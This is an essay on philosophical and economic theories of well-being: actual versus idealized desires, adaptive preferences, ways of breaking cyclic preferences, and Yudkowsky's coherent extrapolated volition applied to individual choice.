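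A wife whose husband hides his contempt for her until she dies is never disappointed by it. She would be disappointed if she found out, and Hubin could treat that as evidence of what she already wants. But the news might change what she wants, and then her disappointment would not be evidence of what she wanted before she heard it.

*The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) defends the view that a person's well-being consists in the things she actually desires being the case. "Knowledge-Modified" theories look instead to what she would desire if she were informed. They can be supported on the grounds that people have some desires only because of false beliefs, and lack others only because they don't know enough. Murphy thinks that neither reason justifies replacing actual desires with informed ones.

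*Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* cites Murphy's article for the possibility that there are no instrumental desires, in which case the man never wanted the petrol. But if the bride wants to marry this man whatever the marriage is like, then on a simple desire theory the marriage contributes to her well-being, however she came to want it.

### What happens later

Heathwood's theory can explain why the marriage is a mistake even if she did want it for its own sake. It adds up the satisfied intrinsic desires in a life, each weighted by its intensity, and subtracts the frustrated ones. He distinguishes two ways in which something can be bad for a person:

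- **Intrinsically bad.** Of two lives that are otherwise exactly alike, the one that contains it is worse for her.
- **All-things-considered bad.** The life she would lead with it is worse for her than the life she would lead without it.

Satisfying an ill-informed desire is often bad in the second way, which is compatible with its being good in itself.

His example of an irrational desire is wanting to avoid the dentist. Suppose that a patient's desire to avoid the drilling has an intensity of 8. If she stays at home, she will have toothache for ten days, and on each of them it will frustrate a desire of intensity 3. (Assume that she never thinks about her teeth unless they hurt, so that she gets no credit for the days without pain.)

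| Choice | Today | The next ten days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the dentist | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Stay at home | +8 | −30 | −22 |

She is better off going, though both choices leave her with a negative total. The drilling is worth it only because of what comes later. To show that nothing is wrong with the desire itself, Heathwood supposes that she will die right after the appointment time whatever she does. She would then be better off staying at home and doing something she enjoyed.

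Her present desires may give her a reason to go, since she may already care more about keeping her teeth than about avoiding an unpleasant hour. Hubin (1991) makes a similar point about wanting to watch the late show every night. This desire may be irrational if it interferes with things that matter more to the viewer, but that doesn't show that it is irrational in any other way.

Suppose, however, that she hardly cares today about next week's toothache. A theory of well-being can still count the desires she will have next week, because it covers her whole life. A theory of reasons based only on her present intrinsic desires implies that she has little reason to go. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, a summary of his own work, Lin (2021) describes an alternative called futurist subjectivism, on which reasons for acting now can depend on present or future desires.

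Neither view guarantees that she will go. In *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999), Hubin accepts that people can be practically irrational, so a reason based on someone's desires may fail to motivate her.

Heathwood's theory also requires that the bride still want the thing while she has it, a condition he calls *concurrence*. Sidgwick complained that the things we most want often turn out to be "Dead Sea apples", which are dust and ashes when we eat them. He thought that better information could warn us in advance. Heathwood replies that if the desire has gone by the time we get the thing, there is no satisfaction to count.

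If the bride enjoys being married for a few weeks and then wants to leave, the marriage is good for her in itself during those weeks but bad for her overall. If she instead dies on the honeymoon, before learning that she and her spouse are incompatible, then on Heathwood's theory the marriage was simply good for her, provided she wanted it for its own sake. Sobel would say that she never really wanted the marriage as it was. I don't expect everyone to agree about this case, since she had a happy honeymoon and no time to regret the marriage.

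### Desires that do not exist yet

Restricting which desires count can remove a benefit but cannot create one. Suppose a man would enjoy pineapple but has never tasted it. If he never tries it, he will never miss it. Unless he already wants to eat things he enjoys, an actual-desire theory can imply that eating pineapple would benefit him only by counting a desire he will have only if he eats it.

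Lin argued in "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize" (2019) that the attitudes that matter to welfare need not be those a person would have if she were fully informed or fully rational. On his proposal, Same World Subjectivism, the relevant attitudes are the ones she has in the possible outcome where she gets the thing. If the man eats the pineapple, he will want its taste while he is eating it. That outcome contains a satisfied desire that is missing if he leaves the fruit on the plate. To compare the two outcomes, we have to predict what he would want, but we don't have to defer to an idealized version of him.

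Counting new desires in this way creates a problem. Parfit imagined someone being offered a drug that gives no pleasure but is highly addictive. The addict would wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose and would always have one at hand. If we add up satisfied desires, accepting the offer seems to make his life much better, which is hard to believe. Heathwood sets the case aside.

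Lin identifies a related problem for futurist subjectivism. A person's future desires can depend on what she does now, so the theory must specify which of her possible future desires give her reasons. He proposes a solution and extends it to an analogous problem for many idealizing theories, so idealizing does not by itself avoid this kind of problem.

Pallies's *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) offers a different kind of subjectivism that seems to handle both examples. On his view, a thing is good for someone, because of her attitude towards it, if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it. The man may already be disposed to take pleasure in eating pineapple, although he has never done so. The addict does not benefit from the drug if he takes no pleasure in having it.

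The verdicts on the four main cases therefore depend on different assumptions:

| Case | When the restriction to intrinsic desires is enough | When later desires are needed | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | Whenever he wants the contents of the glass only as gin | Not needed | Why instrumental desires should not count |
| Dentist | If she already cares enough about her teeth | If she doesn't care yet | Whether later desires give her reasons today |
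| Pineapple | If he already wants food he will enjoy | If he has no such desire | Which possible desires count |
| Marriage | If she wants only a happy marriage to him | If she wants this marriage whatever it is like | Whether it was good for her before she found out |

### Why should only intrinsic desires count?

Enoch's demand for a justification extends to Hubin's restriction. If wanting things makes them good, why should only some wants count?

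One possible answer is that the prisoner wants the hacksaw only to escape, so counting both the hacksaw and the escape would count his interest in escaping twice. We can then leave out the hacksaw because of his own reason for wanting it, without appealing to an ideal of accuracy that he might reject.

Idealization needs more than a restriction that excludes instrumental desires. If the bride wants the marriage for its own sake, the idealizer discounts a desire that is not merely instrumental. Enoch's two challenges are therefore less alike than he supposes. If Murphy is right that there may be no instrumental desires, the restriction might not exclude anything.

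Pallies's theory doesn't need the restriction. In his example, someone wants a ticket to a carnival only as a means of going, gets the ticket, and then cannot go. Most desire theorists say that getting the ticket doesn't benefit her, since her desire for it was instrumental. According to Pallies, she benefits if she finds the thought of having the ticket pleasant apart from the thought of going, and otherwise she doesn't.

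Enoch could ask why attitudes that involve pleasure should be the ones that matter. Pallies has an answer that doesn't depend on the ticket. Two violinists play at a party, and both would prefer the guests to listen. Newbie expects to be ignored and would be thrilled to have their attention. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Pallies thinks attention would be very good for Newbie but make little difference to Diva, while being ignored would be very bad for Diva but make little difference to Newbie. Their dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure explain this difference, but a bare preference for attention doesn't.

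Enoch's challenge is harder to answer for Heathwood's concurrence requirement. Heathwood plausibly says that if he wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer wants it, his desire was not satisfied. But suppose a novelist still wants people to read her last book when she dies, a month before it appears. Concurrence implies that its publication doesn't benefit her. Some people will accept this, but it doesn't obviously follow from the idea of satisfying a desire.

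Other subjectivists try to avoid restrictions. In a dissertation at Birkbeck, University of London, Atus Mariqueo-Russell defends an "unrestricted" actual-desire theory against arguments that it leads to absurd results. A theory with fewer restrictions gives Enoch less to question, but its verdicts are harder to defend.

### Adapting to bad conditions

Suppose a woman grew up where girls leave school at twelve and wives obey their husbands. She wants to run the household as her husband likes, has no wish to study or earn money, and gets what she wants. Philosophers call preferences *adaptive* when people form them by adjusting to poor or oppressive conditions, and many have taken such preferences to show that actual desires are a bad guide to well-being.

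Information would remove some of these preferences. If she believes that girls cannot learn mathematics, meeting a woman who teaches it would correct her. If she gave up on studying because it seemed impossible, Sidgwick's requirement that she judge it attainable might revive the desire. But she may know how women live elsewhere and still prefer her own life. Her preference may persist however many facts she learns, like the early desires that Brandt could not remove.

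Anita Superson argued in "Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests" (2005) that the usual informed desire tests fail because a woman can be fully informed and free of psychosis and still desire to be subservient. She proposed a further test, inspired by Kant, under which such desires are irrational for someone who appreciates her own equal worth.

This would exclude many more adaptive preferences. But appreciating one's equal worth involves a value judgment, not just knowledge of non-evaluative facts, so the test makes the idealization partly substantive. A subjectivist could justify the addition more easily if the woman already cared about being treated as an equal, but a thorough enough upbringing may have kept her from caring about that too.

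In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace these attitudes by appealing to ideal conditions, whether of autonomy or anything else. He also argues that the most natural form of subjectivism without such conditions can explain why the woman's well-being should not be limited to getting what she now wants.

One explanation of this kind builds on Heathwood's discussion of poorly cultivated desires. He imagines that he wants Muzak and mashed potatoes, while his twin wants Mozart and fine cooking. Both may get what they want, but he is likely to get bored, and his twin may have stronger desires to satisfy. His twin's life can therefore go better even if nothing is wrong with wanting Muzak.

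Suppose the woman's present desires have a total intensity of 10 and she satisfies all of them. If she had an education and her own income, her desires might have a total intensity of 30, of which she would satisfy 22 and leave 8 frustrated, for a net total of 14. She would be better off, even though none of her desires are frustrated now. We can reach this conclusion without denying that the household she runs is good for her.

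The result depends on her opportunities. If she acquired the new desires but her conditions stayed the same, she might satisfy only 12 and leave 18 frustrated, for a total of −6. She would then be better off keeping her modest desires. Heathwood says the same about someone who will never be able to afford concert tickets. This seems right, but it does not excuse the conditions she lives under.

The case is harder if her upbringing makes her desire to obey so intense that her satisfied desires now total 40. The theory then ranks her life of obedience above an educated one, for the same reason that it seems to recommend Parfit's drug.

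One might object that these desires are not truly hers. Heathwood thinks a desire can be "inauthentic" only in the sense that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires, and hers may not. He could say instead that her life lacks dignity or achievement, which he distinguishes from well-being, and that oppression is wrong even when its victims' lives go well for them. But most people think oppression is wrong partly *because* it is bad for its victims.

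An informed-desire theory does no better in this case if she would keep the same desires after learning the facts. Lemaire therefore seems right that adaptive preferences don't support idealization. He also claims that they count against it, which is less clear. Information does help when the preference rests on a mistake about what women can do. When it doesn't help, actual-desire and informed-desire theories both have trouble.

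### How far the theories disagree

People often learn from experience what idealizers would have them imagine. The man finds out about the petrol at the first sip, and the bride finds out about her marriage within the year, so the later desires that an actual-desire theory counts are often well informed. In such cases the two kinds of theory usually agree about what is good for someone and disagree about why. For Heathwood, missing the dentist is bad for the patient because she will actually have a toothache that she hates. For Railton, it is bad because a fully informed version of her would want her to go, so he, unlike Heathwood, has to explain why a desire that nobody has makes something good for her.

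Some objections apply both to theories that count only actual desires and to theories that idealize them. Heathwood thinks his own theory is probably false because of desires about remote events. In Parfit's example, someone meets a stranger on a train, hopes the stranger will succeed, and never hears of him again. It is odd to say that the stranger's later success benefits the person who wished him well. More information need not change that person's wish. Lin defends actual-desire theories against idealizers, but he rejects nearly all forms of subjectivism because of what they imply about newborn babies.

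Actual-desire and idealizing theories differ when information would change a desire but the person never gets it. The dinner guest is an easy case for an actual-desire theory, because he likes eating with his friends and it doesn't matter that vivid pictures of their digestion would put him off. Ignoring what someone would want if informed causes trouble in the case of the wife whose husband secretly despises her, because on Heathwood's theory that marriage can be good for her. Anyone who thinks her ignorance makes the marriage worse for her, even though it frustrates none of her desires, has a reason to look beyond her actual desires.

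## Correcting preferences and choosing among the corrected ones

The woman who prefers flat X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X may agree that she has to give up at least one of these preferences but not know which. The man who mistakes petrol for gin doesn't have this problem, because once he learns what is in the glass, he loses one desire and keeps the others.

His case calls only for *correction*, replacing a preference that rests on a mistake. Hers also calls for *selection*, choosing among several corrected rankings that contain no mistake. An *admissible idealization* is a way of correcting a person's preferences that leaves no identifiable mistake. If the admissible idealizations rank her options differently, and nothing about her or the facts favours one of them, it is indeterminate what she would want if idealized. A *selection rule* is a rule for choosing in that situation.

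The phrase "what she would want if she were informed and coherent" makes it easy to miss the difference between correcting preferences and choosing among the corrected ones, because it sounds as if there is only one answer. A theorist with a good reason for correcting people's preferences may then assume that the same reason supports whichever corrected ranking he arrives at.

### Three ways to break a cycle

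Add a fourth flat, W, a damp basement that the woman likes less than the other three. She can break the cycle by reversing any one of her preferences among X, Y and Z:

| Preference she reverses | Corrected ranking, best first | Worth to her of 55 m² instead of 50 | Worth to her of 60 m² instead of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z over X | X, Y, Z, W | 60 | 60 |
| X over Y | Y, Z, X, W | 60 | 30 |
| Y over Z | Z, X, Y, W | 30 | 60 |

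The last two columns give monthly amounts that would produce each ranking. Z costs 1,000 a month, Y 1,050 and X 1,100, so each extra five square metres costs her 50. In the top row, the extra space is always worth the money. In the middle row, 55 square metres is nearly all she needs. In the bottom row, five extra metres do little for her, and ten would make room for a piano, but that isn't worth X's rent to her.

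These attitudes are all sensible, and she knows the flats so well that more information wouldn't help her choose among the attitudes. Each would also protect her from the money pump.

If we put the three corrected rankings to a vote, the majority has the same cycle she started with, because two rankings place X above Y, two place Y above Z, and two place Z above X. Each repair reverses a different preference in the cycle, so every preference survives in the other two repairs. (The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that a majority can have cyclic preferences even when every voter is consistent.) Counting points doesn't help either. If a flat gets 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last, then X, Y and Z get 6 points each, and W, the only flat with the same position in all three rankings, gets none.

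She may hold some of her preferences more firmly than others. If she only slightly prefers X to Y, and the other two preferences matter to her, she has a reason to reverse that one and rank Y first. This reason comes from her own attitudes, so nobody has to choose for her. The difficulty remains only if she holds all three about equally firmly.

We have also assumed that she should reverse as few preferences as possible. If each extra five square metres were worth 40 to her, she would rank the flats Z, Y, X, W, which reverses two of her preferences instead of one. It is hard to see why 40 is a less reasonable value than 60. The rule of minimal change is itself a selection rule and needs its own defence. One defence is that a correction shouldn't disturb more than the mistake requires. But the woman may think that Z, Y, X suits someone as careful with money as she is, and the rule would then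 exclude the ranking she finds most natural.

### Other ways for corrected preferences to diverge

The order in which people learn the same things can affect which preferences they end up with. Suppose the would-be hermit spends three months in a remote cabin and three months in a house with six other people. If he goes to the cabin first, he gets used to the quiet and later finds the house unbearable. If he goes to the house first, he makes friends there and misses them in the cabin. Either way he has had both experiences, and we can suppose he has no false beliefs about either place.

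In Sobel's ice-cream test, the toothpaste gives the taster a false impression of what they are choosing. The hermit's friendships instead change what he cares about, and waiting a few more weeks won't reveal what he would have cared about without them.

Options that a person can't compare are another source of divergence. A woman who can't rank a career in music against one in medicine needn't regard the two as tied. If they were exactly tied, an extra 100 a month for doctors should make her prefer medicine, but it may well leave her as undecided as before. Her preferences are compatible with ranking either career first. Harsanyi's axioms require a consistent ordering of all the options, so applying them to her means filling this gap, which isn't the same as removing an error.

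Finally, a theorist has to choose the idealizing conditions before idealizing anyone, and different conditions can give different results. The reluctant addict's drug is desirable on Sidgwick's test but not on Lewis's. The patient prefers drug A if she reads an accurate leaflet about the side effect, and drug B if she watches an accurate film instead. Some of these disagreements may disappear on closer inspection, because one of the conditions may give people a worse picture of their options. If both conditions survive scrutiny, we have two admissible idealizations.

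### Not knowing what the idealized self would want

Indeterminacy is easy to confuse with ignorance. Suppose a friend is 70% confident that the man who has never eaten pineapple would love it. There is presumably a fact about whether he would, and the man can find out by trying a slice.

Suppose we could count the admissible ways of informing the hermit, and 70% of them would leave him preferring the cabin. This figure doesn't measure anyone's uncertainty, because somebody who knew everything about the hermit and about cabins would still arrive at 70%. A test to find out which preference he would *really* have would therefore be worth nothing, whereas a perfect test was worth up to 3 units to the patient choosing between two drugs.

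A psychologist who fails to predict what the hermit would want may need better data, or there may be no single thing to predict, and in practice we often can't tell which. If some further fact about him or the world would settle the matter, we should look for it. We need a selection rule only if there is no such fact.

### Leaving the ranking incomplete

Under the most modest rule, one option is better for a person than another only if every admissible idealization ranks it higher. X, Y and Z are then all better for the woman than W, but the rule does not rank them against one another. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel use a related incomplete ranking in welfare economics.

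Under this rule, we claim no more than the corrections support. Anyone who says that Y is better for her than X has to explain what is wrong with the corrections that rank X higher, and there is nothing wrong with them. But the woman has to choose somewhere to live, and the rule excludes only the basement.

Being unable to rank options can also lead someone astray over a series of choices. Suppose the woman choosing a career has a job in music at 3,000 a month. She swaps it for a place in medicine, which she can't rank against it. Later she swaps medicine for a job in music at 2,900, which she can't rank against medicine either. She now has the same job at lower pay, though she never chose something she liked less than what she had at the time. She can avoid this if she remembers what she has given up and refuses anything plainly worse. That rule is a sensible guide to her choices over time,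 but it adds nothing to our knowledge of which career is better for her.

### Letting the person decide

The woman could also simply choose a flat. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that when a person's reasons don't determine what to do, she can commit to one option and thereby give herself a new reason. If the woman commits to Y and starts to think of it as her home, she has a reason to stay there that she wouldn't have had if she had committed to X.

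This proposal suits subjectivism well. A commitment is one of her own attitudes, and since none of the three repairs contains a mistake, nobody else is entitled to overrule her. But commitments matter only where her other reasons leave the question open. She can't make W the best flat by committing herself to it, and the man with the petrol can't make it good for him by resolving to drink it.

Her choice may be arbitrary. She might take Y because the sun was shining when she looked round it. That would be a bad way to find out which flat was best, if there were a fact about it, but she has already found out all she can. Her commitment should also last, because if she commits to a different flat every week, she will go back to paying for swaps.

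The timing of a commitment matters more. The bride committed herself to her sweetheart without knowing what their marriage would be like. If such commitments counted in the same way as the woman's choice of flat, they would shield people's mistakes from correction. A subjectivist should therefore use a person's commitments only to choose among her corrected rankings, not to decide which rankings count as corrected. This rule is hard to apply because people make most of their commitments before they have corrected all their mistakes.

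Giving this role to choice also affects how a person should think about her idealized self. She may imagine that her idealized self has already settled what is good for her, so that she only has to predict the verdict and obey it. But suppose a theory holds that Y is good for her if and only if she would *choose* it when fully informed. Now give her full information and let her ask whether Y is good for her. The answer depends on whether she would choose it when fully informed, which she now is, so she is back with the choice she was trying to make. At some point she has to make up her mind without a verdict to copy. (This circle is less of a threat if the theory appeals to what she would want or enjoy, because she may just notice that she wants Y.)

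### Assuming the worst

Economists have studied how someone might move from an incomplete ranking to a complete one. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) consider a person who has too little evidence to settle on one probability for each event, so she works with a set of probabilities. They give her two rankings. The *objectively rational* one contains the preferences she can convince other people are right, and the *subjectively rational* one contains those that other people can't convince her are wrong.

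On their theory, the two rankings work like this:

- **Unanimity.** It is objectively rational to choose f over g if and only if f's expected value is at least as high as g's on every probability in the set.
- **Maxmin.** It is subjectively rational to choose f over g if and only if f's lowest expected value across the set is at least as high as g's.

The patient choosing between two drugs illustrates both. Suppose the evidence shows only that the risk of drug A's side effect is between 10% and 40%. Drug A is worth 10 − 30*p* to her, where *p* is that risk, and drug B is worth 5 for certain. She can also choose no treatment, which is worth 0.

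| Option | Value if the risk is 10% | Value if the risk is 40% | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 7 | −2 | −2 |
| Drug B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unanimity ranks B above no treatment but doesn't rank A against either of them. Maxmin ranks B first, no treatment second and A last.

Two conditions connect the rankings. *Consistency* requires that every objectively rational preference also be subjectively rational, so the complete ranking may add to the incomplete one but not contradict it. *Caution* applies to choices between an uncertain option and one that gives the same result whatever happens. The person must regard the certain option as at least as good unless she can show that the uncertain one is. Given some further standard axioms, the two conditions hold exactly when unanimity and maxmin use the same set of probabilities and the same values for outcomes.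 According to *Objective rationality* (2016), Consistency lets us use the same values for both rankings, and Caution makes the relevant probabilities the same.

This framework fits the distinction between correction and selection fairly well. Gilboa and colleagues think that someone with cyclic preferences can be brought to see that she is wrong, so transitivity belongs to subjective as well as objective rationality. But when the evidence doesn't rank two options, a person who ranks them anyway may have made no mistake that anyone could show her. They add that it is ultimately an empirical question which axioms people accept, and that the answer may vary with culture and personality. The experiments in which people revised cyclic preferences more readily than Allais's preferences are evidence on this question.

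Consistency is hard to reject, since it would be odd to have a convincing case for a preference and then choose against it. Caution is much more demanding, as Gilboa and colleagues admit. In the example, it leads the patient to choose no treatment over drug A, although A is better at any risk below one in three. She could be less cautious by using a smaller set of probabilities for her complete ranking than for her incomplete one. She could even use a single probability, but then she would have to justify choosing it when the evidence allows many others.

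The model also assumes that she can rank outcomes when she knows what she will get. She is uncertain about the side effect, not about how much she minds it. The woman with the flats, by contrast, knows what she will get, but her tastes don't settle which flat she wants. To apply the same rule to her, we would have to treat the three repairs like three probabilities and choose the flat whose lowest value is highest.

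The result depends on where we put zero. Using the amounts in the first table, we can work out how much better or worse each flat is than Z after rent, according to each repair. We can do the same with X or Y as the starting point:

| Flat we count as zero | Lowest value of X | Lowest value of Y | Lowest value of Z | Flat that maxmin favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −10 | −20 | X |
| Y | −20 | 0 | −10 | Y |
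| Z | −10 | −20 | 0 | Z |

Whichever flat we start from wins. The patient's case doesn't have this problem because the value she places on each outcome doesn't depend on how likely it is. Each of the three repairs is a different way of valuing the flats, and the example gives us no basis for putting them on a common scale. We could measure everything from W if we knew that W had the same value under all three, but that would be a new assumption about her tastes.

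We can avoid choosing a zero by looking at regret, which is how far a flat falls short of the best one under each repair. The greatest regret is then 20 for each of X, Y and Z. Averaging also gives a three-way tie.

She has a reason to follow a cautious rule if she dreads ending up in a home she will come to dislike. Someone who would rather take a chance on a wonderful flat doesn't have that reason, and a subjectivist can't say that they ought to be more afraid.

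### Spread and muddle

Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal for AI that Muehlhauser and Williamson applied to a single person, draws an unusually explicit distinction between ignorance and other defects. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B, since he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

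Fred is like the man with the petrol, in that correcting his ignorance leaves only one answer to what he wants. Yudkowsky thinks most questions are much harder. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we ask what he would want an AI to do. We would have to imagine him after years of education. Different versions of Fred would then give different answers, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of them.

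Yudkowsky uses three measures for such cases, and calls them ad hoc:

- **Spread** is the extent to which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or random, as when there is a 30% chance that she will want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is the extent to which they contradict one another. If she got the banana she wouldn't want it, and if she didn't get it she would complain.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now.

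The woman with the flats starts out muddled, since whichever flat she takes, she would rather have another. Each repair removes the muddle, but different repairs produce different preferences, so something like spread takes its place. Correcting an incoherence can therefore create a need, not visible before, to choose among the corrected preferences.

Spread also mixes ignorance with indeterminacy. Yudkowsky allows the chance of wanting a banana to depend on quantum randomness, on fixed but unknown facts, or on a calculation too hard to carry out. Better information or more computing power would reduce the spread in the last two cases but not in the first. An AI deciding whether to keep investigating or to stop and let people choose needs to know which kind of spread it faces.

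Correcting preferences can widen or narrow the range of choices a person might make. Yudkowsky suggests that someone may be unable to decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, yet would predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person. But if she is unsure what sort of person she wants to be, that uncertainty may affect many of her other choices.

Yudkowsky's selection rule mostly calls for restraint. Where the future course of humankind is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. He also wants the AI to listen more readily to a "no" than to a "yes". If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecakes, for reasons nobody now understands, he thinks that would probably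 be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage people to fill their lives with them.

The three repairs give this asymmetry some support, because they lead to the same answer about which flat to avoid but different answers about which to take. But it isn't a general law, since people's corrected preferences could match on the best option and differ on everything else. Forbidding an option can also be as bad for a person as requiring one, if the person would have chosen the forbidden option.

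Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules before he finished the essay. He came to think that weighing agreement against disagreement might be a good way to run a society but a bad way to begin, since it could make an early error too hard to undo. He wanted the AI's initial procedure to work out what procedure people would prefer and then replace itself with that one. He recognized that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and he was prepared to accept any of them if people ended up somewhere good to live. That seems reasonable for an engineer, but a subjectivist needs to say whose preferences would make the place good, and the answer may depend on the final procedure.

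A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the AI to what most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably agree on wanting. Nearly everyone might agree, for example, that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. Applying this rule to a single person would be close to leaving her ranking incomplete, except that the rule requires most of the extrapolated people to agree, not all.

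The blog post *CEV* objects that the more we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make them cohere. Its main reason is that people differ more in their abstract ideals than in their concrete choices, and Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" gives those ideals a large role. The post suggests making humanity's wishes coherent first and extrapolating them afterwards.

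The order matters, even for one person. Suppose the woman doesn't know that flat Y is above a nightclub, and would rank it below X and Z if she did.

1. **Information first.** She learns about the nightclub and now prefers Z to Y. She still prefers X to Y and Z to X, so the cycle has gone and she ranks the flats Z, X, Y.
2. **Coherence first.** She breaks the cycle by reversing her preference for Z over X, which gives X, Y, Z. Then she learns about the nightclub and moves Y to the bottom, which gives X, Z, Y.

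In this case it is better to begin with information. The woman who made her preferences coherent first gave up a preference for Z over X that she could have kept. Beginning with coherence may be better for a large group whose members are drifting apart, but one person who does so risks choosing between preferences before finding out whether a choice is needed.

### Is any idealization privileged?

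Some philosophers think that the existence of many idealizations threatens the whole project. Ripstein, Lillehammer and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, part of the symposium in which Lewis presented his test of imaginative acquaintance, have all raised versions of the objection that no way of idealizing people is privileged. We can put it as a problem about where the standard for choosing an idealization could come from:

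- **From independent values.** We could choose the conditions that best help people to see what is worth wanting, but a subjectivist can't appeal to such values.
- **From the person's actual attitudes.** We could use whichever conditions she trusts, as Rosati suggests. But she may be torn about them, or trust a method that she would reject if she saw where it led.
- **From her idealized attitudes.** We could use the conditions that she would choose if she were idealized. We would then need to know which idealization to use when asking her.

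Requiring a person to endorse the procedure after going through it doesn't help us choose between procedures. Suppose most people who spend two weeks at a retreat come away convinced that retreats are the best way to discover what one really wants, while those who spend the two weeks at home with their families, reading and talking, come to think that staying home was much better. Both procedures meet the requirement, and a procedure that works by wearing people down could meet it too.

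Enoch notes that his objection is different from the one raised by Johnston, Ripstein and Lillehammer. His question would remain even if there were only one way to idealize. In terms of his watch analogy, their objection is that several well-charged watches show different times. A subjectivist could answer either objection and still face the other.

The two answers are nevertheless connected, because a reason for idealizing also helps to rule out some idealizations. If Sobel is right that the purpose of idealizing is to give people an accurate picture of their options, we can reject the desires someone has on heroin, and also the retreat if it works by keeping its visitors tired and hungry. A critic may still object that accuracy is itself a normative standard, but that objection concerns the justification for idealizing rather than the number of idealizations.

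The objection shows that the justification may not single out one set of conditions. Accuracy may not determine whether the hermit should try the cabin or the shared house first, or how long he should stay in each. Some ways of idealizing him can still be better than others, just as a doctor with no reason to choose one of two equally effective medicines over the other can still have an excellent reason not to prescribe a poison.

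### How much disagreement is too much?

Disagreement among admissible idealizations matters most when it concerns the preference we wanted to correct. Every plausible way of informing the man with the petrol leads him to put down the glass. It may be indeterminate whether he would then prefer beer or lemonade, but that casts no doubt on the correction. The hermit, however, keeps his preference for the cabin under some admissible idealizations and loses it under others. We therefore can't say that preferring the cabin was a mistake, although he may have been mistaken in many ways about what the cabin would be like.

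This suggests a conservative rule: keep a person's actual preference between two options unless every admissible idealization reverses it. The burden of proof then falls on anyone who wants to overrule her. Under this rule, the hermit's preference for his cabin stands and the preference for the petrol is overruled. But the rule fails for the woman with the flats. Each of her preferences among X, Y and Z survives in two of the three repairs, so she keeps all three and her preferences remain cyclic. No rule that considers each pair separately can remove her mistake, because it lies in the combination of the three preferences.

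We can roughly measure how much correction achieves by counting the pairs of options that all admissible idealizations rank the same way. The four flats make six pairs. The three repairs agree on the three pairs that include W, and that agreement would remain if we also admitted the rankings that reverse two of her preferences. If some admissible idealizations had her loving damp basements and putting W first, the full set would agree on none of the six pairs. Correction would then be useless for choosing a flat, though she would still have reason to stop paying for swaps.

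How often people are in that position probably depends on what we correct. Accurate information about means tends to bring people's choices together. Patients who value the outcomes alike but disagree about the risk of the side effect will all prefer drug B once they learn that the risk is 40%. New experiences can drive choices apart when they change what a person cares about. A fully informed self would need many such experiences, and just ten can come in 3,628,800 different orders. Many of those orders might lead to the same preferences, but that isn't guaranteed. Requiring full information is therefore more likely to leave a person's corrected preferences indeterminate than removing particular mistakes is.

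Returning to actual desires won't help the woman with the flats, because her actual preferences form the cycle. It may not help the hermit either. He now wants to live alone, but a theory like Heathwood's also counts the desires he will have later, and those depend on whether he goes to the cabin or the shared house first. If he would be glad of whichever choice he made, and would satisfy his desires equally well either way, his actual desires don't settle where he should go.

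## Estimating informed preferences in economics and acting on them

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own brand for $1.99. Economists usually measure what something is worth to people by what they give up to get it, so they infer that a shopper who picks Bayer values it at least $4.30 more than the store brand. But as Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) point out in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, both products have the same active ingredient and dosage. If she pays extra only because she wrongly thinks the cheaper tablets are weaker, the $4.30 reflects her false belief and not a benefit to her.

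Governments face the same problem when they regulate what people buy. A 2007 American law set efficiency standards that banned traditional incandescent light bulbs. The official analysis predicted that the standards would save consumers $27 billion to $64 billion over thirty years, according to *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015). But consumers were already free to buy efficient bulbs. If their choices showed what was best for them, the ban could only make them worse off, leaving aside pollution and other effects on third parties.

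Buyers may have been overlooking the running costs, or the officials may have been overlooking something buyers cared about, such as the light itself. To find out, we need to estimate what people would buy if they knew about the running costs and took them into account.

### Preferences as evidence

An economist who thinks that welfare consists in satisfying preferences has to explain why the aspirin shopper's informed preference should replace her actual one, which Enoch says subjectivists can't do. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson avoid the problem in "Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics" (2009). They treat a person's preferences as evidence of what would benefit her, and deny that satisfying them is what makes her better off. They think her preferences are good evidence when she is trying to benefit herself and is a good judge of how to do it.

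This makes correction easy to justify, as it was for Pigou. The shopper has misjudged the tablets, so her choice is poor evidence of what would benefit her.

The same view explains why we should set aside some preferences that contain no mistake. If a man gives a month's wages to famine relief, that isn't evidence that giving makes him better off, because he wasn't trying to benefit himself. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences needs a separate rule to exclude this preference.

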